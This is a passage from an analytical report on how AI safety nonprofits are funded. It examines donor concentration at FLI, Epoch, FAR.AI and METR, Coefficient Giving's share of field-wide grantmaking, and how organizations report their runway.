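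The list also doesn't include the size of Epoch's reserve. Epoch does disclose that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. As with MIRI's investments, the drawback is that share prices and donations could fall together.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and gives grants to other organizations. One donor provided 99 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to the note on concentrations in its audited *Financial Statements* for that year. By that measure, FLI depends on one funder even more than Epoch does.

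The note does not name the donor, but it must be the Lightcone Foundation. Another note, on transactions with related organizations, lists $45,197,838 in grants from the foundation, and FLI's total revenue was $45.4 million. FLI's other donors gave $36,821 in total. The Lightcone Foundation is a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong.

FLI's own reserve would last about a month at its 2025 rate of spending. Its accounts show $4.1 million available for general use at the end of 2025, against spending of $46.2 million during the year. More than half of that spending, $26.7 million, went on grants to other charities. Because FLI owed only $43,000 in grants it had already promised, it could stop most of its grantmaking quickly. Without grants, the $4.1 million would last two and a half months.

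Even the $4.1 million figure overstates FLI's reserve, because it includes $1.6 million that others owed FLI and leaves out most of FLI's unpaid bills. FLI had $2.9 million in cash, no investments and $1.4 million in short-term debts, so its liquid unrestricted reserve was $1.5 million. That would cover about 12 days of spending at the 2025 rate, or four weeks if FLI made no grants.

FLI has operated for several years with figures like these, which would suggest an emergency at most nonprofits. This traces back to a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The table below uses ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* for 2021 and FLI's own accounts for later years.

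| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the Lightcone Foundation | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 21.05 | 45.20 |
| Gifts from everyone else | 670.53 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Spending, including grants | 16.07 | 379.04 | 16.32 | 17.40 | 46.19 |
| Net assets at year-end | 537.06 | 11.58 | 1.21 | 5.09 | 4.28 |

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) net assets fell by $525 million in 2022. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it lost $150.8 million on its investments that year and gave $372.7 million to other charities. One of those grants was $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a fundraising website. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but FLI gave away only $26.7 million that year, and 2022 is the only year in which its grants were large enough to include it.

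The foundation has been sending money back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) since 2023. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, both dated 2026. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record donated investments of exactly those amounts for 2023 and 2024, so Kindora's dates are almost certainly wrong again.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) public explanation of its finances fits this history. On an earlier version of its *Finances* page, FLI reported $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024 and said it had covered the rest from "our endowment". FLI's own balance sheet contained no endowment, only $5.1 million in unrestricted net assets, so the money must have been in the Lightcone Foundation. On the current page, FLI refers more carefully to "funds functioning as an endowment". An ordinary reader would not expect from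 either phrase that the funds belonged to a separate charity.

### How much the Lightcone Foundation holds

FLI's true position depends mostly on the foundation's assets, for which the public figures are old or unclear. Siviq lists net assets of $147.7 million and no debts at the end of 2022. Kindora dates grants totaling $46.0 million to 2026, but the two to FLI suggest that all of them are from 2023 and 2024. The foundation then gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. Subtracting both amounts from the 2022 net assets leaves $56.5 million.

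This estimate ignores running costs, any grants to others in 2025, and investment returns, which could be large. Kindora's page also shows an unlabeled figure of $174.4 million. If that is the foundation's total assets at the end of 2024, the foundation must have added about $73 million through gains or new gifts over the previous two years. It would then have had about $129 million left after paying FLI in 2025, before any other grants or changes in value.

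FLI's spending grew by 165 percent between 2024 and 2025. At the 2025 rate, $56.5 million would last 15 months and $129 million would last 34, if all of it went to FLI. FLI could therefore have a few years of security if the larger estimate is right, but may need new donors soon if the smaller one is. The foundation also supports other groups, however, and about $20.7 million of the $46.0 million went to them, mostly to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Improve the News Foundation.

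The main danger for FLI is that the Lightcone Foundation's money runs out or loses its value, as much of it did in 2022. Epoch's funders could instead decide to stop, since Coefficient Giving chooses freely among many applicants and Good Ventures can decline to pay. The Lightcone Foundation exists to support the Future of Life group's work. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, leads the foundation, and FLI's executive director sits on its board. Buterin has no formal role in FLI's decisions, and FLI describes his gift as unconditional, so the payments would continue if he changed his mind.

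The public support test does not show how much FLI depends on one funder, because FLI does not rely on the test for its public charity status. According to the audit, FLI is a supporting organization, a charity that exists to support one or more other public charities. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, based on tax filings, lists FLI's purpose as supporting the Future of Life Foundation, a related nonprofit. A supporting organization can keep its public charity status even if one donor provides nearly all its money.

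Any comparison of FLI's 99 percent with Epoch's 96 percent therefore needs an explanation. Treating FLI and the Lightcone Foundation as one group with a large reserve and very little new income would make more sense. FLI's accounts do not combine the two, and an outsider would need the foundation's latest return to do so.

### FAR.AI and METR

FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, describes its funding as diverse. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI argued that having several funders would help it "weather funding environment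 changes".

That may be right, but the announcement doesn't say how much each funder promised. It would be accurate whether the largest had committed $7 million or $27 million. The number of funders can also be misleading, since Epoch lists nine donors and one of them gave 96 percent of the money. An organization that loses 25 percent of its budget might have to freeze hiring, but losing 90 percent could force it to close.

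Some of the $30 million may also have been unpaid at the time, and the announcement doesn't say which years the money covers. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, so the money would run out faster than the organization's past spending suggests.

METR's funding looks more varied, although it does not publish amounts either. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient Giving. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which supervises advanced AI models for the EU.

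METR received its first very large grant through The Audacious Project, which brings several donors together to fund ambitious projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced money for joint work with the research organization RAND. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an AI-generated summary of the announcement, puts METR's share at about $17 million. If that is correct, the grant equalled about two years of spending at METR's 2024 rate. METR may therefore have depended heavily on this one source for a time, even though several donors funded it.

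METR cannot have recorded the whole grant in its 2024 return. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a charity data site, lists revenue of $13.6 million. The page dates this figure to 2025, but its spending and net assets match METR's 2024 return. Part of the grant may have been conditional, or METR's previous legal home may have recorded it. According to an AI-written summary on the same page, no source provided half or more of METR's revenue. This is weak evidence because the summary gives no basis for the claim.

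METR has also become stricter about whose money it will take. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies developing the most advanced AI. METR takes no money from AI companies themselves.

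These rules protect METR's credibility, because it evaluates those companies' products. They also exclude some of the people most likely to care about its work and be able to fund it, which would make a large funder harder to replace. FLI has a similar problem, since it refuses money from large technology companies, companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and governments. Epoch accepts contracts from AI companies, and FAR.AI accepts grants from an industry-supported fund, so both have more potential sources of money.

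METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and a significant amount of free usage, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A funder share based on cash leaves this support out, and Schedule A excludes donated services from its calculation of support. If a company withdrew its help, METR would have to pay for usage itself and might not be able to buy the same access at any price.

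## How concentrated funding is across the whole field

An organization that loses its largest funder needs another with enough money to take over. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 of the main funders. Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of their combined giving in 2025. Its expected share for 2026 is 54 percent, but most of that drop depends on plans that newer funders may not carry out in full.

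| $ million | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
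| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **Concentration index** | **0.54** | **0.33** |

Manifund does not total its columns, so the last three rows are calculated from its figures. The 2025 index corresponds to a field with 1.8 funders giving equal amounts, and the 2026 index to a field with three.

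Some of these funders are new or little known. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, formerly called Polaris Ventures. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish branches, pools money from more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, is a platform on which donors share evaluators and make grants together. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis to give a combined $650 million in 2026, about three-quarters of the money expected from funders other than Coefficient Giving.

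### Checking the figures

Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds in its public grants database. One of them, which accounts for $85 million, also pays for work on other global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a lower figure, $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That description does not mention policy, and a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), puts its AI governance team's grants that year at more than $140 million. If the $351 million excludes those grants, the true total is more than $491 million.

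The 2026 figure has a similar problem. The job advertisement gives an expected total of about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity combined. In September, however, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI, and counted over $150 million for biosecurity separately. The September statement is later and more specific, so Manifund's $1 billion is probably about right.

The estimates for the four newer funders are weaker:

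- In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate for the whole year. By 1 November the foundation had published no list of these grants, although it does name recipients in other programs. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, lists 163 local nonprofits that share $50 million.
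- Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. It now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
- Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare.
- Astralis planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026. It separately aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of the money it mobilizes this year may not reach grantees until later.

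Most of these problems would make the newer funders look larger than they are. The next table shows how much the uncertain figures could change the results.

| Year | Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The $351 million covers all its AI work | 69% | 0.50 |
| 2025 | Manifund's figure of $409 million | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2025 | The $351 million leaves out $140 million for governance | 76% | 0.59 |
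| 2026 | Its $1 billion includes $150 million for biosecurity | 50% | 0.29 |
| 2026 | Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 |
| 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 62% | 0.42 |
| 2026 | The four newer funders give half of what Manifund expects | 65% | 0.45 |

Coefficient Giving therefore gave more than two-thirds of the listed money in 2025 under any of these assumptions, and probably between half and two-thirds in 2026.

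Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Removing BlueDot's whole row, those Manifund grants and one fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons would lower the total by about $16 million, or less than 1 percent.

Missing funders are a larger gap. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, whose audited accounts show $26.7 million in grants for 2025. Including it would lower Coefficient Giving's share that year from 72 to 69 percent. The table also leaves out general foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, for example, records $450,000 over two years for meetings between leading scientists on AI risks. Unlisted funders would have had to give about $250 million in 2025 to reduce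 Coefficient Giving's share to half. Government and company funding might come close to that, but much of it goes to universities or is given as computing power.

The public grants database is a poor check on the 2026 figures. In mid-October it showed $287 million for the year across the two funds, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving said it had committed in August alone. The database is missing Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Calculating Coefficient Giving's share from the database alone would make the field look much less concentrated than it is.

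Commitments also differ from payments. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. Epoch's list of funders shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a third of that amount. Epoch seems to have listed one year's instalment, while Coefficient Giving counts the full three-year grant in 2026. Organizations will therefore receive less than $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026, and some of the money in the 2026 column will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

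### Earlier estimates

Older estimates of Coefficient Giving's spending are far smaller. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $46 million in 2023 and $336 million in total since 2014. If those figures are right, Coefficient Giving committed more in August 2026 than in roughly its first decade of work on AI.

Part of the increase comes from a change in what is counted. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, nearly four times the site's figure for the year before. Some of that jump is probably growth, but Coefficient Giving's total includes security and field-building, and it can include grants that outsiders cannot see. The growth since 2024, from $168 million to $351 million and then to more than $1 billion, is easier to trust because all three figures come from one source and describe the same programs.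 Longer grants may still account for some of the last increase.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) totals can depend heavily on which grants are counted. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $42.3 million for its two rounds in 2023 and $24.0 million for its two in 2024, a fall of 43 percent. The chart on SFF's homepage shows a rise over the same period, from $33 million to $41 million. The 2023 announcements include $9.6 million in grants organized by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, which the chart apparently leaves out. In 2024 SFF also began making grants without applications, which may explain why the chart's figure for that year is higher than the total for the announced rounds.

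Manifund's newer database of AI safety grants, Trace, has the same difficulty. It listed $2.8 billion in grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. New grants could explain some of the increase, but better coverage of old ones probably contributed. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that its totals for funders that do not report their giving are guesses.

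One older estimate conflicts with these figures. In 2025 Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would then be only 22 to 37 percent of the field, yet the same article describes its share as concentrated. The estimate must cover a wider range of work or donors than Manifund's table. The 72 percent for 2025 is Coefficient Giving's share of giving by the specialist funders that an independent AI safety nonprofit would normally approach. Its share of AI safety philanthropy, broadly defined, may be much lower.

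### Counting by ultimate donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) nearly doubled its giving in 2026, but the extra money in its main round came from Dustin Moskovitz. In the spring, SFF named Jaan Tallinn as its only donor and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). By mid-October it had recommended $63.1 million in the main round alone, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was almost unchanged from the $34.3 million SFF recommended on his behalf in 2025. Moskovitz now provides 46 percent of the main round, so SFF funding may do less to reduce an organization's reliance on him.

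Tallinn and Moskovitz also fund Lightcone Commons. When it launched, founder Oliver Habryka listed a tentative $10 million from Tallinn, conditional on other donors giving another $10 million, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The expected size of the first round has since risen from about $20 million to $45 million. Launch pledges account for only about $24 million of that, so Moskovitz may be giving more than $5 million. Manifund found that the Lightcone Commons site no longer shows how much either man is giving and had published no grantees by 1 November.

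Almost all of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion also comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the organization expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures, plus additional money from other donors it advises. Adding $29 million through SFF and $5 million through Lightcone Commons brings the couple's total to $1,034 million, or 56 percent of the listed money. The concentration index rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Direct gifts, such as Moskovitz's $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would add slightly more.

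The same calculation is harder for 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025, while Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in calendar 2025. The figures cover different periods, and one may include promised money that the other leaves out, but other donors could have provided a substantial part of the $1 billion. If some of their money went to AI safety, the couple's share in 2025 was below 72 percent.

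Counting by donor barely changes the field's index because Coefficient Giving is already so large, but it can make much more difference to a single organization. For example, FAR.AI's five principal supporters are Coefficient Giving, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, and some of the same donors may be behind several of them. Coefficient Giving has funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The AI Safety Fund's donors include Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

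This kind of overlap dates back to at least 2021. In July of that year, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, made $982,469 in grants. Its report on those grants, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), also disclosed that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. A group with grants from both the fund and SFF could have been receiving Tallinn's money through each of them.

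Having both SFF and Coefficient Giving as funders still gives an organization some protection if Coefficient Giving's staff lose interest in its work, because SFF's evaluators can recommend a group that Coefficient Giving has turned down, and Moskovitz may then pay for it. It helps much less if Moskovitz loses his fortune or stops funding AI safety. Other donors' giving could fall at the same time, since much of the new money expected in the field depends on AI companies' stock market listings (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

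Some funders also share evaluators. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for SFF in 2025, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. An organization they rate poorly could lose support from both.

Lightcone Commons also shows why a funder's share of a group's funding is an imperfect guide to how much the group would lose if that funder left. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) describes how it divides the money. Each donor states how much they would value each additional dollar to each organization, and the donors then take turns giving to whichever organization is highest on their list. Suppose two donors have $10 million each, and both think that group A should get the first $10 million and group B the next. They will each pay half of both grants. If one donor leaves, the other will pay for all of group A's grant and none of group B's,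 so group B loses everything and group A loses nothing, even though each got half its grant from the donor who left. In practice donors disagree, and the value they place on extra money falls gradually, so the losses would be less extreme, but the organizations that donors consider least urgent would still lose most.

### How much of the money one organization could get

Six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and Manifund expects those six to give $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Most of the rest goes to groups that funders find themselves or to applicants who fit a specific call. Established organizations usually know the main funders already, so the lack of a general application may not stop them, but limits on subject, place and size are harder to get around.

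| Funder | Main focus or limits | Size of grants | Ways to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophic risks; Good Ventures declines some work | $12,000 to $160 million | Calls for training, events and new organizations |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Unpublished | None for AI safety |
| Longview | Set partly by the donors it advises | Unpublished | No open calls |
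| Macroscopic | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | $100,000 to $15 million | Email, but it rarely replies |
| Astralis | Asia and Europe | Unpublished overall | Occasional calls |
| SFF | Mostly risks of human extinction from AI | About $550,000 on average in 2026 | Rolling |
| Schmidt Sciences | Mostly academic research | Up to $1 million in a recent call | No open AI safety calls |
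| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new groups and new projects | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Rolling |

A US policy group would be a poor fit for Astralis's funding, and a group that studies only technical safety would be a poor fit for much of Macroscopic's. The two funders also have a joint call, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It is worth about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Although the table of funders lists the two separately, this call is a single opportunity for applicants.

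Political work is especially hard to fund. Coefficient Giving cites some conservative policy groups as an example of work that may not suit Good Ventures, and says that right-leaning groups benefit from recognizably right-leaning funders and European groups from European ones. The company that runs SFF's grant process does not want to recommend work that it expects to inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not forwarded some applications that SFF's evaluators wanted to fund. A policy group could therefore be unable to get money that is available to a research group of the same size.

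Small-grant programs add to the number of funders in the field, but almost nothing to what an established organization with 30 employees could raise for payroll. BlueDot's 1,276 grants average about $7,200. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range it says large funders cannot serve. That round funded 33 of 581 applications.

Muehlhauser explained that good organizations can also remain short of money because Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to reconsider every grantee every few months. He wrote that some are trying to diversify their funding, but that money from other funders is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.

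Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want most of their income to come from elsewhere. In 2025, the field as a whole could not have met that goal with the listed money, because Coefficient Giving gave $409 million and the other listed funders gave only $157 million. If every recipient had limited Coefficient Giving to half of its grant income, and the other funders had given no more, Coefficient Giving could have placed only $157 million. Some groups can still meet the goal, especially if they earn fees or have donors outside the table.

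The goal can also make a smaller funder more important than its share suggests. Coefficient Giving notes that when a grantee sets such a limit, each dollar from another donor can allow about one more from Good Ventures. Losing that donor could then cost the grantee about twice the donor's gift.

The largest grants would be the hardest to replace. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $548,000 for METR, mostly as a matching pledge. That was less than one month of METR's 2024 spending. SFF's largest recommendation that year was about $2 million. Epoch's $22.7 million instalment from Coefficient Giving is more than a third of SFF's main round for 2026. Redwood's grant averages at least $35 million a year, slightly more than Tallinn gave to all 114 organizations in that round.

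## What organizations say about their own runway

Fundraising appeals and annual reviews are often more recent than accounts and tax filings, and some include plans for a shortfall. But no auditor checks them, and organizations rarely explain what they count as runway. Most of the statements below date from late 2025, so the organizations' finances may have changed a lot since.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

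On 4 December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked donors for $400,000. CLR is a London charity that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing extreme suffering, for instance through conflict with one another. It wanted to expand in 2026 while keeping its target of 12 months of reserves. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to buy more computing power. CLR did not say how many months of reserves it already held or what it would do if it raised less.

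A 12-month target doubles the first-year cost of any lasting increase in spending, because the reserve must grow by the same amount. Hiring someone who costs $100,000 a year takes $200,000 in the first year. On that basis, $400,000 would support only $200,000 of new yearly spending, or $40,000 to $67,000 for each of three to five new employees, with nothing left for computing. CLR was therefore probably counting on other income too, unless its reserve was already above the target.

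Official figures suggest that CLR was close to its target at the end of 2024. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity, income exceeded spending by £1.66 million in 2022 and £1.03 million in 2023, then fell £0.05 million short in 2024. CLR moved its operations into this charity at the end of 2021, so the charity probably held little before then. If so, it would have had about £2.6 million at the end of 2024, or 13 months of spending at that year's rate. Its liquid unrestricted reserve was probably smaller.

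When it was short of money in late 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in a fundraising appeal that it had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent and taken other measures, including voluntary pay cuts, to extend its runway to six months. If the budget cut alone accounts for the improvement, the same money would have lasted about four months on the original budget.

The appeal set three goals. The last column below is an estimate that assumes meeting the smallest goal would have paid for three more months at the same rate of spending.

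| Goal | Amount | Runway | Implied monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | $250,000 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | $306,000 |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | $312,000 |

CLR's main fundraising goal would have added twice as many months of runway as its minimum goal, but it required almost three times as much money. CLR planned to use part of the money to reverse some of its cuts, which would have raised its monthly spending. It chose nine months as the minimum to give itself time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder. If it missed the minimum, it might have to downsize, or do so sooner.

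### Statements from other organizations

Palisade Research, which tests whether AI agents resist human control, reported about seven months of runway in December 2025. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* that it had funding until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget.

Among smaller groups, Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, warned in 2025 that it might close within weeks. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research program, asked for money to run its next program and additional money for runway. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, published its budget but not its runway.

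| | Date | Runway stated | Goal | Yearly budget | If it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | December 2025 | None | 12 months of reserves | £2.36 million spent in 2024 | Unstated |
| Palisade Research | December 2025 | About 7 months | Operate through 2026 and hire | Unstated | Unstated |
| Forethought | Late 2025 | Until mid-December 2026 | Until June 2027 | $4.1 million, or $5.1 million with expansion | Hire or support fewer researchers |
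| AI Safety Camp | Winter 2025–26 | None | $126,000 for the program, $180,000 with runway | Unstated | Unstated |
| Arkose | 2025 | Weeks until closure | One year | More than $200,000 | Close |
| Talos Network | Late 2025 | None | €500,000 from new donors | €2.5 million | Fewer government placements |

Palisade's seven months of runway would have ended around July 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had agreed to match donations up to $1,133,000, so a fully successful appeal would have brought in $2.27 million. Palisade wrote that this would help it operate through 2026 and hire four to seven people. If the money was enough for both, Palisade was spending less than about $450,000 a month at the time. This limit is rough because Palisade may have expected other income.

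Forethought could not rely on the field's largest funder to extend its runway. Its leader told a reader that Coefficient Giving still recommended the group to other donors, but Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought was not a good fit. Forethought was therefore mostly seeking money from private donors who shared its priorities, and doubted they could easily fill the gap.

### Different meanings of runway

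Calculating runway from planned rather than past spending can halve the figure. Suppose an organization spent $2 million last year and holds $2 million in unrestricted cash. At last year's rate, the money lasts 12 months. If the organization has since doubled its spending to $4 million a year, the money lasts six. If spending climbs steadily from the old rate to the new one over the coming year, it lasts just under nine.

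Forethought's figures allow the same comparison for a real organization. At $4.1 million a year, about $3.9 million would cover January to mid-December 2026. On the $5.1 million expansion budget, spent evenly over the year, the same money would run out in early October. Forethought was unusually clear about its assumptions. It priced both budgets to the same end date, at $2.4 million for the baseline and $3.9 million for expansion, and explained that it held spending constant after 2026.

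Planned budgets can also be too high. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Budget 2024* gives a full budget of £2.97 million and a median estimate of £2.26 million. A reserve covering 12 months at the median would cover only nine months of the full budget. CLR's charity spent £2.36 million that year, much closer to the median, although the budget and the spending figure do not cover exactly the same activities. MIRI (2025) also based its two-year target on planned spending. If it had used the $7.1 million it expected to spend in 2025, its funding gap would have been $4.2 million instead of $6 million.

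Even a budget labelled "minimal" may leave room for cuts. Mox, a shared space for the AI safety community in San Francisco, set its minimal budget at $1.6 million a year but spent at a rate of about $1.2 million. Mox says it still delivered close to what it had planned for its middle budget of about $2 million. A reserve of $1.2 million would have lasted nine months on the minimal budget and about 12 at the actual rate.

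Organizations also differ on which money they count as runway. Forethought wrote that it "has funding" until December, which could mean cash in the bank or could include promised grants. Palisade did not say whether its seven months included expected donations. Talos expected about 80 percent of its 2026 budget from previous donors, enough for nearly ten months of the year. Most of its past money came from Coefficient Giving, so if Talos counted the expected money as runway, the figure could fall sharply as soon as Coefficient Giving left.

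An organization can also have cash that it cannot spend on its most urgent costs. At the time of an earlier appeal, AI Safety Camp had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that money was for participants' stipends, and it had nothing for salaries. In another appeal from that period, its organizers wrote that they had "no personal runway left", apparently meaning that they could no longer afford to work unpaid. A small group can therefore keep operating after its reserve runs out if its staff have savings, which do not appear on its balance sheet.

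Some appeals use "runway" for money the organization hopes to raise. AI Safety Camp sought $54,000 for "runway" on top of the cost of its next program. If it reached that goal, it also planned to look for another organizer, whose pay would use up that money. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, equated $954,800 in new donations with about 12 months of runway, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. That was the cost of another year, but a reader could easily mistake the 12 months for the time Apart had left.

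Finally, organizations differ in what happens when their runway ends. Arkose faced closure within weeks while it still had some money. It planned to combine that money with $200,000 in donations to operate for another year, but it closed. It had applied to all the major funders of this type of work and received little or no feedback, and with a short runway it decided against redesigning its program to suit them. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, likewise said his organization had 30 days before it would have to shut down.

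Dismissals can come much earlier than closure. An organization with seven months of money might need to keep two months' worth for notice pay, final bills and winding up, leaving five months to find a new funder. To avoid closing, it might dismiss some staff in the second or third month so that the rest could stay longer. Its employees would reasonably care more about when those dismissals might happen than about the seven months.

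In an earlier appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen listed what each amount would fund: ten projects for $15,000, a full program of 25 projects for $40,000, and a third organizer and 35 projects for $70,000. The appeal raised $45,115. This format suits a program that can shrink, but it would be harder to use for an organization with permanent staff and a long lease.

### Bias in voluntary statements

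Organizations publish their runway mainly when they are asking for money, so the published figures are probably shorter than usual. Suppose five organizations have six months of runway and five have 24, for an average of 15 months. If four of the first group and only one of the second publish accurate figures, the published average is 9.6 months. The cases collected here are also too few and too different to average.

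Recipients of large grants have less reason to publish a runway figure. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, has too little detail for readers to convert the money into months of runway. Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution as evidence that this early funding paid off, not to show how long Resolution can operate.

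Fundraising events may not ask organizations about their reserves. For the 2025 Marginal Funding Week on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the *Marginal funding* prompt asked organizations how they would use extra donations. It invited any other helpful information but did not specifically request reserves or runway. Forethought's post for the event left out the end date of its runway, which readers had to find on its fundraising page.

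A short runway gives donors a reason to act now, but it can also make them worry that the organization will close anyway. A reader of CLR's 2022 appeal asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR replied that the money would still help if it had to downsize, and would be wasted only if CLR became insolvent in the near future, which it considered very unlikely. Arkose addressed the same worry by collecting offers first and asking for the money only if the offers added up to enough. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, posted on Manifund by Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, set a $20,000 minimum. Manifund returns donors' money if a project misses its minimum.

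Organizations also have reason to keep a short runway private because announcing that they have four months left may drive employees to safer jobs and make recruiting harder. This could leave some very short runways unreported and partly offset the bias toward short figures. An organization might also try to reassure its staff by counting grants it only hopes to receive as income, which would make its published runway too long.

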